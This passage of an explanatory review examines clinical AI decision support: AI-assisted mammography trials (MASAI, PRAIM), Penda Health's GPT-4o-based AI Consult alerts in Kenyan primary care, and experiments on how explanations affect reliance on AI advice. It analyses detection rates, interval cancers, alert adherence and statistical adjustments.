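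Transpara's score, like Epic's sepsis score, is not a percentage risk. ScreenPoint set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 21% got a 1 and 7.2% got a 10. If a tenth had scored 10, the rule would have required about 28 more second readings per 1,000 women. A programme that adopts the rule therefore has to check how the scores are distributed in its own population before it can predict the workload.

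### More cancers from fewer readings

A computer randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported screening or standard double reading after the images had been taken. The 16 radiologists knew which group they were reading, and rolled a die before each session to decide which it would be. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report these results for the whole trial:

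| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false positives and 44% fewer readings.

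Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues stress that none of the increase came from low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Most of the extra invasive cancers were also small and had not reached the lymph nodes. This would be expected if the AI had led to earlier diagnosis, but also if some of those cancers were never going to grow much.

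The advantage grew during the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers. Subtracting those women from the totals gives roughly 7.2 cancers detected per 1,000 women in the AI group for the rest of the trial, against 4.6 in the control group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to use the AI and perhaps trusted it more. That wouldn't explain why the control group's detection rate fell from 5.1 to 4.6, so chance probably contributed too.

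### Readings saved and cancers found

The trial's counts show where the savings came from. For every 1,000 women in the AI group, there were:

- 1,000 first readings
- 72 second readings for a score of 10
- 7 second readings because the software had failed to give a score
- 76 readings at consensus meetings, where two radiologists reassessed 38 difficult cases.

That makes 1,155 readings per 1,000 women, compared with 2,075 in the control group, so the rule saved 920 readings. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist does 50 readings an hour, so this would save about 18 hours. Nobody measured the actual time, and the remaining readings may have been slower because they included marks to check.

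Lång and colleagues also report the cancers found at each score among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The table lists 10H separately from the other scores of 10 and omits 306 women without a score.

| Score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, except 10H | 2,385 | 227 | 72 | 30 |
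| 10H | 490 | 189 | 136 | 278 |

More than half of the cancers were in the 10H group, which contained 1.2% of the women. The single-read groups contained 92% of the women and 15% of the cancers.

The 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 that second readings found in the meta-analysis would add roughly 9% to what one radiologist finds. If that percentage held at every score, second readings for the 36,815 women with scores of 1 to 9 would have found about three more cancers, or one per 11,000 readings, compared with one per 160 for scores of 10. This assumption may make the rule look safer than it is, because a cancer that the AI scores low may also be hard for people to see, and a second radiologist might then add more than 9%.

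The recall instruction for 10H let radiologists use their judgement, and they recalled only 189 of these 490 women. Of those recalled, 136 had cancer. The radiologists overrode the software's flag for the other 301. Many of those overrides must have been correct, or false positives would have risen sharply, but we can't tell from the screening results how many of the 301 had a cancer that the radiologists missed.

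### Why interval cancers are the test

If a lone radiologist misses a cancer, the woman gets a normal result and no biopsy, so the miss doesn't appear in the screening data. The 338 cancers found are therefore weak evidence that single reading was safe, because a large increase in detection among women with a score of 10 could hide a decrease among the rest.

Many missed cancers are later diagnosed as interval cancers, which are cancers found after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Not all of them are reading errors. In retrospective reviews that Lång and colleagues cite, about 20% to 30% looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram, while others may have been invisible or not yet present. Randomisation should give both groups about the same number of unavoidable interval cancers, so if single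 reading misses more cancers overall, the AI group should have more of them in total.

MASAI's main outcome was therefore the interval cancer rate, with at least two years of follow-up. The researchers decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The raw counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

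| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 20 mm | 38 | 48 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial narrowly met its target, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues acknowledging that the trial was too small to show this. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, and the published results do not cover deaths, so Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* overstates the findings when it calls this the first time AI has been shown to improve outcomes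 for breast cancer patients.

Most of the improvement in screening sensitivity (the last row) comes from the higher detection rate and isn't separate evidence of benefit, even though the difference is statistically significant. Sensitivity rises with every extra cancer found, harmless or not. If the AI group had found its 76 extra cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

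Screening and follow-up together found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Since the groups were randomised, similar numbers of women in each should have had the disease, so most of the 65 cancers missing from the control group are probably still undiagnosed. If they appear at the next screening, using AI led to earlier diagnosis, but if many never appear, it led to overdiagnosis.

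MASAI supports the whole procedure, but the overall rate of interval cancers also can't show that single reading did no harm. In earlier studies, the same version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers, so more than half might be expected among women whose mammograms one radiologist would read. If single reading had caused ten extra interval cancers in these women, while the AI prevented 21 among women with a score of 10, the total would still have fallen by 11.

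Separating the two requires scores for the control group. Lång told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is now running the same software on the control group's mammograms to compare women with similar scores. The researchers are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening.

### PRAIM and the safety net

In PRAIM, a German study, two radiologists still read every woman's mammogram, but the AI influenced how each of them read it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from the Berlin company Vara, some of whose staff co-wrote the study.

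Vara's software tagged a mammogram as "normal" in the worklist when its confidence was high, which was the case for 57% of the total. A "safety net" covered the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision. The software showed no result for the mammograms in between.

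The safety net interrupts radiologists only when they disagree with the AI about a case on which the AI is confident. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations could have triggered it, but it appeared for only 2,233 because radiologists had already called many of them suspicious. Radiologists changed their decision for 1,077 of the 2,233, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a good rate for an alert that interrupts a radiologist. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because another radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them.

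Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of these rejections may be detrimental overrides, like those suspected in LungIMPACT, but only follow-up can show how many of the women had cancer.

The "normal" tags were rarely wrong, as far as the radiologists could tell. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, about one in 7,700. They spent a median of 16 seconds reading each tagged examination, compared with 30 for untagged ones and 99 for those in the safety net. A short look may be enough for a healthy mammogram, but it also makes radiologists less likely to notice the AI's mistakes.

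### When radiologists choose the cases

After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in PRAIM's AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI.

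An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists reported it in Vara's viewer. Some radiologists used that viewer for the mammograms tagged "normal", then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the old software could zoom in on all four images at once, which Vara's initially could not, and made it easier to share notes at consensus conferences.

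This habit could have ruined the comparison. If a radiologist reads 600 "normal" mammograms with AI and the other 400 without it, nearly all of the cancers will be among the 400, so the AI will appear to find almost none, however useful it is. AI also affects the control group, because the radiologist knows that the software did not label those 400 normal.

The researchers discovered the problem during the study and changed their analysis. For each examination, they estimated the probability that its radiologists would use the AI, based on who they were and whether the examination was tagged "normal". They gave the most weight to examinations whose radiologists were about as likely to use the AI as not.

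| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the AI's apparent advantage in finding cancers and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways, including a test with a fake intervention, which correctly showed almost no effect. The adjustment is reasonable, but it can't correct for factors missing from the data, such as a radiologist switching viewers because an image looked difficult. Random assignment, as in MASAI, avoids this problem.

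The types of cancer found are another reason for caution. In situ cancers made up about 60% of the increase of one cancer per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. PRAIM's 2025 results don't include interval cancers, so they can't show whether the additional diagnoses prevented later cancers.

### The score, the marks or the second reading

Extra reading can't explain MASAI's advantage over standard screening. Two radiologists read the mammograms of women with a score of 10, as they would have in the control group, and one read everyone else's. The AI group did have 65 more consensus meetings, but that is about one per 800 women. Second readings may still have found some of the cancers in the high-risk group, and the trial can't show how many of those a single radiologist with AI would have found.

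That leaves the score, the marks and the instruction to recall women in the 10H group, all of which applied to the women who had most of the cancers. A radiologist might have recalled a woman because the marks revealed a tumour, the score made a doubtful shadow more worrying, or the instruction made recall the default. In PRAIM, the alert and the marked area arrived together, so their effects are equally hard to separate. A radiologist asked to look again might have found some of the 204 cancers without being shown where.

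In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and the remaining one could not see its output while reading. This approach found about 4% more cancers than standard double reading. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may be due to radiologists seeing the scores and marks, or to different software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, advises against pooling such trials because they were designed to answer different questions, which also makes comparisons between them weak evidence. In the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, Ambinder and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI assistance, according to AuntMinnie.

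The separate effects matter most when the AI is wrong. If Transpara gives a low score to a mammogram with a visible cancer, the woman loses three protections at once. No second radiologist reads the images, no mark appears on them, and the one remaining radiologist sees a score suggesting there is little to find. An eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues suggests that the score's influence on that radiologist is a real danger. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that false AI suggestions changed how radiologists searched the images, and warns that they may search less when the AI wrongly finds nothing.

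The planned analysis of MASAI's control group should help, because examinations with scores of 1 to 7 had no marks. Any difference between the groups at those scores must come from showing the score, from single reading, or from both. Separating all three effects would take a trial that randomly varied whether radiologists saw the score, whether they saw the marks, and whether one or two of them read the mammogram. Until then, a programme that adopts single reading to save staff time but leaves out the scores or marks can't count on getting MASAI's results.

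## Warnings at three levels of urgency in Kenyan primary care

In MASAI, a high score brought in a second radiologist, but many primary care clinics in Kenya have no senior clinician to consult. Patients there often see a clinical officer, who has had three years of training and a year of supervised work. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has given its clinical officers AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model. It checks a patient's notes while the clinician is writing them and interrupts if it finds a serious problem.

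AI Consult covers almost any complaint, from a cough to chest pain, and every alert includes a written reason and a suggested action. Studies of it therefore show how clinicians respond to mostly sound advice when they can see the reasons for it.

### How an alert reaches the clinician

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Some work for Penda and others for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, the model that AI Consult uses.

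Penda's electronic record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. When the clinician fills in a field and moves on, the system sends GPT-4o everything entered so far, except details that identify the patient. It also sends a prompt with instructions for judging that part of the visit. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider, in under three seconds on average.

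| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Strep throat diagnosed after a positive test |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore | A baby with loose stools, but no record of how many |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge | An unnecessary antibiotic for a toddler with diarrhoea |

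The clinician has to look at a red pop-up, but can acknowledge it and change nothing. After any change, AI Consult checks the record again, and the new result is likely to be yellow or green if the change dealt with the problem.

In one published case, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a two-year-old who had been vomiting. The child's blood test showed a low haemoglobin of 9.9 and very small red cells, which are signs of anaemia, but the clinician hadn't included anaemia in the diagnosis. The red alert listed both results and recommended looking for the cause. The clinician then added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

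That reason was easy to check because both results were in the record. It is less certain whether the reason explains the colour, because the prompt requires GPT-4o to give the colour first and the reason afterwards. AI Consult also shows no risk or confidence score, so a borderline red looks the same as an obvious one.

### Why Penda stopped waiting for clinicians to ask

The first version, introduced in February 2024, ran only after a clinician clicked a button and chose a type of feedback. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) tracked its use across 258,106 visits. The share in which clinicians used it rose from 4% to 47% in eight months. Korom and colleagues put its eventual use at about 60%.

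Clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar, so it couldn't catch the mistakes they didn't suspect, where a second opinion would help most. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians may underuse any tool that waits for a request. Clinicians also preferred short answers, choosing a one-paragraph summary for 61% of their requests and the full consultation of several paragraphs for 15%.

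Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the answers they rated, but they often didn't act on the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which clinicians had requested the full consultation. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of these visits, yet in 62% the clinician changed nothing in response.

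The same review found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians followed 67 of these (58%) at least partly, but by the reviewers' count they acted on only 22% of the advice that could have made their own plans safer. When the researchers audited the most serious harmful outputs, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians follow that kind of advice by leaving their plan unchanged, whereas following good advice means changing it, so part of the gap may reflect inertia rather than bad advice being more persuasive.

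Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically and found several timing problems in testing. The developers first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. They then had the tool check each field as the clinician left it, which solved this problem but created a loop. If a red pop-up appeared while the clinician was typing in the next field, acknowledging it counted as leaving that field. AI Consult then checked the half-written entry and flagged it as incomplete with another red pop-up. The engineers had to stop acknowledgements from triggering checks.

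Even the green tick was a correction. Without it, clinicians stopped and waited in case an alert was on its way.

### Setting a threshold in words

AI Consult's prompt defines each colour in words. It has no numeric threshold like the one a hospital can raise or lower in a sepsis model. The prompt also gives worked examples, each with a short case and the correct response. In one, a woman with fever, flank pain and signs of infection in her urine is diagnosed with a simple bladder infection. The correct response is red, because she probably has a kidney infection. In another, a teenager with mild pain on the lower right side is diagnosed with appendicitis. The correct response is yellow, because the diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

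Penda adjusted the thresholds by changing these definitions and examples. It added examples in which missing vital signs led to a red alert, since no examination is complete without them. It also had to relax its standards for the patient's history, because early versions produced red alerts for so many missing details that acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked. In the later prompt, Penda tells GPT-4o not to use red for a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat.

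Written thresholds are flexible, and any doctor can read and criticise them, but the effects of changing them are harder to predict than with a numerical threshold. Raising a numerical threshold can only remove alerts, and the hospital can calculate in advance which ones. Rewording a prompt may change the colour of cases it wasn't meant to affect, so each new wording needs testing on real notes.

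Some clinicians still found the red alerts excessive. One complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. During the 2025 study, at least a third of visits began with a red alert. A clinical officer at Penda told Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour. At that rate, the team would face about two compulsory interruptions an hour. By comparison, the safety net in PRAIM covered 1.5% of mammograms.

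### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda turned on the new version for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other clinicians, AI Consult ran silently, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

To measure errors, 108 physicians chosen by OpenAI, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They didn't know the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The first column of figures below compares the two groups from March onwards, after a month of familiarisation. The other columns show how often physicians found an error, grouped by the last colour AI Consult gave (or would have given).

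| | Reduction in errors with AI | Errors when last colour was red | Errors when last colour was yellow | Errors when last colour was green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The reductions are relative. Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%. The figures also imply that the share with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%.

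The colours discriminated fairly well for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not at all for tests. Physicians found errors in a third of the treatment plans that had a green tick, so a clinician who takes green to mean that the plan is correct could stop checking too soon.

These error rates depend on the judgement of physicians who often disagreed. Two of them rated each of 1,387 visits, and Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

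κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For treatment errors, the kappa for agreement between physicians was 0.22. They found errors in about half of the treatment plans, so two of them would agree about 50% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.22 means they agreed about 61% of the time. Because they didn't know which clinicians had AI, their disagreement adds noise but shouldn't favour either group.

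A bigger worry is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study its users' notes were about a fifth longer than the other group's. The scoring guide gives the lowest treatment score to an antibiotic with no indication in the documented findings. The same prescription could therefore be scored as an error or as correct, depending on how fully the clinician recorded the findings.

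Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with AI reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. This difference could easily be chance, and only 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### Coaching and the fall in red alerts

The new alerts changed little in the first month. Clinicians left about 35% to 40% of visits "in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the record was still red, which was about the same as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors that month was only 4.3%, and its confidence interval included zero.

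Penda then began coaching its staff. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, managers contacted clinicians who ignored it, and each clinician learned how their "left in red" rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI and stayed at 40% among the rest. Coaching probably explains much of the drop, but not necessarily all of it, because Penda had also made the software faster and improved the prompts during the first month.

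The share of visits that *started* with a red alert fell too, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Since a first alert comes before any advice on that part of the visit, Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the software accepts. But first alerts about treatment also became less common, and fuller notes explain that less well.

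This kind of coaching carries a risk, because a clinician whose manager tracks their red alerts has a reason to act on all of them, including the wrong ones.

### What the safety reports show

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had access to AI Consult. In three of those seven, AI Consult had given a red or yellow alert that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed it. In another three, it failed to suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug unsuitable for early pregnancy. In the seventh, the notes contained too little information for it to help. The reviewers found no case in which its advice caused harm.

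One of the three unheeded warnings concerned an infant who died. The baby had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and several red alerts recommended giving oxygen and checking the breathing again. Korom and colleagues write in their discussion that clinicians ignored critical alerts in some cases, but they are more cautious about this death in their results. It happened in the first weeks, when red alerts did not display reliably and the software did not yet record acknowledgements, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. It is therefore unclear whether the case calls for better software, because the alerts went unseen, or for better alerts or training, because the clinician ignored them.

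The other patient who died was a young adult in the group without access, who had chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software, running silently, had produced several red alerts about examining the heart and lungs more closely.

Korom and colleagues judge both deaths potentially preventable, which is plausible because the advice was specific and fitted the danger. However, nearly half of all visits at the time started with a red alert, so a red alert in the record of a patient who later died is unremarkable by itself.

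### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed patients more closely in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in running the trial.

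The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
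|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The trial did not show that AI Consult helps patients, but it didn't rule out a modest benefit. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic for a tool that gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

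Many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may barely change outcomes. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 2,000 sets of notes. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan were each about 70% higher with AI. But when the researchers checked specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly, they found no clear difference. Those checks involved few patients (315 for antibiotics), so they could have missed an improvement. Still, one would expect this pattern if AI Consult improved the notes more than the care.

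The trial may also have understated the effect. It began in the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended, so any control clinicians who had used AI Consult in that study could have kept what they had learned.

### How the adjustment reversed the result

A slightly higher share of patients had treatment failures with AI than without, so the raw odds ratio is 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio is 0.77, which favours AI. The made-up figures below show how this reversal can happen without anyone making a mistake.

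| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI reduces failures at both clinics but appears to increase them overall, because most of the AI patients went to clinic A, where failures are more common with or without AI. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

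The real trial had the same kind of imbalance because it randomised clinicians, not patients, and each clinic had only six or seven of them on average. One clinic, Zimmerman, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. Another, Pipeline, contributed 90 and 585. To allow for this, the researchers used a model of roughly this form:

log odds of failure = baseline + effect of AI + difference for this clinic + difference for this clinician

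The adjusted odds ratio comes from the second term and compares patients with and without AI as if they had gone to similar clinics and clinicians. A single clinician with many patients and many failures can shift the raw total considerably, but the last term lets the model attribute some of those failures to that clinician.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and the main analysis adjusted for clinics and clinicians. The imbalance is a likely explanation for the reversal, but confirming it would require the failure rates at each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent results because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

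A statistical model estimates that the odds of treatment failure would be 23% lower in a like-for-like comparison, but the estimate is too uncertain to establish whether the odds would be lower or higher. Michigan Public describes the outcome as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which mistakes the odds ratio for a change in the number of failures; that number did not fall by 23%.

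### A thousand red alerts

The trial's most useful evidence on reliance comes from an expert review of 1,000 red alerts. The reviewers rated the advice, noted how far the clinician had followed it, and judged whether the clinician's decision was justified. A flow diagram published with the trial gives the counts needed to combine these three assessments.

| Clinician followed the advice | Alerts | Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | Neutral advice | Unsafe or inappropriate advice | Clinician's decision justified |
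|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 195 | 180 | 6 | 9 | 180 |
| Partly | 573 | 532 | 25 | 16 | 86 |
| Not at all | 232 | 206 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 918 | 40 | 42 | 284 |

About 92% of the advice was safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it. The reviewers considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified, and in 701 of those the clinician had followed the advice only partly or not at all. This is large-scale under-reliance, similar to that of the Johns Hopkins doctors who dismissed more than a quarter of true sepsis alerts.

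Clinicians showed some ability to tell safe advice from unsafe advice. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice outright, compared with 22% of the safe advice, but they were about as likely to follow unsafe advice in full (21%) as safe advice (20%). The percentages for unsafe advice are imprecise because they are based on only 42 alerts.

The 71.6% of decisions judged unjustified depends heavily on partial adherence (the middle row), which made up two-thirds of those decisions and which the reviewers seldom accepted. An alert may recommend several things at once. The one about the two-year-old with anaemia suggested correcting the diagnosis, investigating the cause and considering further tests. A clinician who only corrected the diagnosis might count as partly following the alert, even though they had recognised the most important problem.

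"Safe and appropriate" is also a lower standard than "useful". A reminder to record a missing breathing rate is nearly always appropriate, but it won't always affect treatment. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who spoke to Michigan Public, finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong otherwise. If that is typical, many alerts that clinicians ignored were correct but not very useful. Others may have arrived too late, because some clinicians write their notes after the patient has gone to collect the medicine. A reviewer who sees only the record may not know that a drug was out of stock or that the patient refused a test.

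Even with generous allowance for all this, clinicians rejected 130 of the 494 alerts in the top category, "definitely safe and appropriate".

### Reasons were not enough

Every one of these alerts came with a reason and an action, and clinicians had to acknowledge each alert, but they did not fully follow most of the advice. The reasons may still have improved adherence, but this can't be determined because no group of clinicians received the same alerts without them.

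In the Kenyan studies, clinicians' reliance on the alerts changed although the alerts kept the same basic form. In the 2025 study, clinicians left half as many visits in red after Penda improved the software and started coaching. The randomised trial added no incentives to follow the advice. Consultations in the trial took 11 minutes in both groups, but in the earlier study clinicians with AI spent about three minutes longer on each visit than those without. Clinicians in the trial may have spent less time on the alerts, or the two studies may have measured time differently.

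The tiers also did not work entirely as intended. Red alerts were meant to be rare enough to justify interrupting clinicians, and yellow ones minor enough to ignore. Njeri's best example of the tool's value was a yellow alert that recommended checking the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold, because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She could have left the alert unopened, since it was yellow. Making such alerts red would remove that risk but interrupt clinicians more often.

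Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o, which both studies used. They would probably give less unsafe advice, which made up 4% of the advice in the trial. But even with GPT-4o, the larger loss came when clinicians did not act on good advice. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) argues that model performance is no longer the limiting factor. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the thousand red alerts support it. A better model could still improve reliance by leaving out correct but unimportant alerts, since clinicians might then take more notice of the rest.

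## Experiments on whether explanations and confidence scores help clinicians judge AI advice

Unlike the Kenyan studies, experiments can isolate the effect of explanations by giving some people advice with an explanation and others the same advice without one. The setting is usually less realistic, because participants judge a few images on a website with no patient waiting. But the researchers know the right answers and can decide when the AI will be wrong.

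An experiment on whether clinicians rely on AI appropriately has to include wrong advice. If the AI is right in all 12 cases of an experiment, a doctor who checks every suggestion and a doctor who copies every suggestion can both score 12, and an explanation that only makes doctors copy more will appear to help. Most experiments include little wrong advice because they are designed to imitate a good AI, so they measure the harm from bad advice less precisely than the benefit from good advice.

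### Persuasive text and lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin. Columbia University's biomedical informatics department reports in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that the work appeared in Nature Medicine on 4 August 2026. The figures below come from the preprint.

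Each participant saw an AI's diagnosis in one of four displays, assigned at random:

- the prediction with the AI's confidence in it
- a heat map
- three similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction
- a short text giving reasons for the diagnosis.

The diagnostic model produced the heat map and the similar images. The text came from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, which had no part in the diagnosis. GPT-4V received the photograph and the diagnosis, whether right or wrong, and was prompted to give reasons for it. The text therefore justified the diagnosis without showing how the diagnostic model had reached it.

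The lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten of them. Overall, the participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change for each display, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
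| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Neither differed significantly from the result for the plain prediction, but the gap between gain and loss was significantly wider with text (34.5 points, compared with 23.2 for the plain prediction). Text made lay people follow the AI more but did not help them recognize when they should.

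The last column looks like good news for text, but it depends on how often the AI was wrong:

average effect = share right × gain when right − share wrong × loss when wrong

For text this is 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1, or about 7.7. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, text would beat the plain prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time would make people perform worse than they would with no AI. On these figures, any AI accurate enough to be useful would look better with persuasive text attached. So average accuracy can't be the only test of an explanation, especially where one kind of error is much worse than the other.

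Missing a melanoma is the worse error in this task, but nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles. Accuracy rose by 11 points for harmless moles and barely changed for melanomas, so the AI reduced false alarms without helping people find more cancers.

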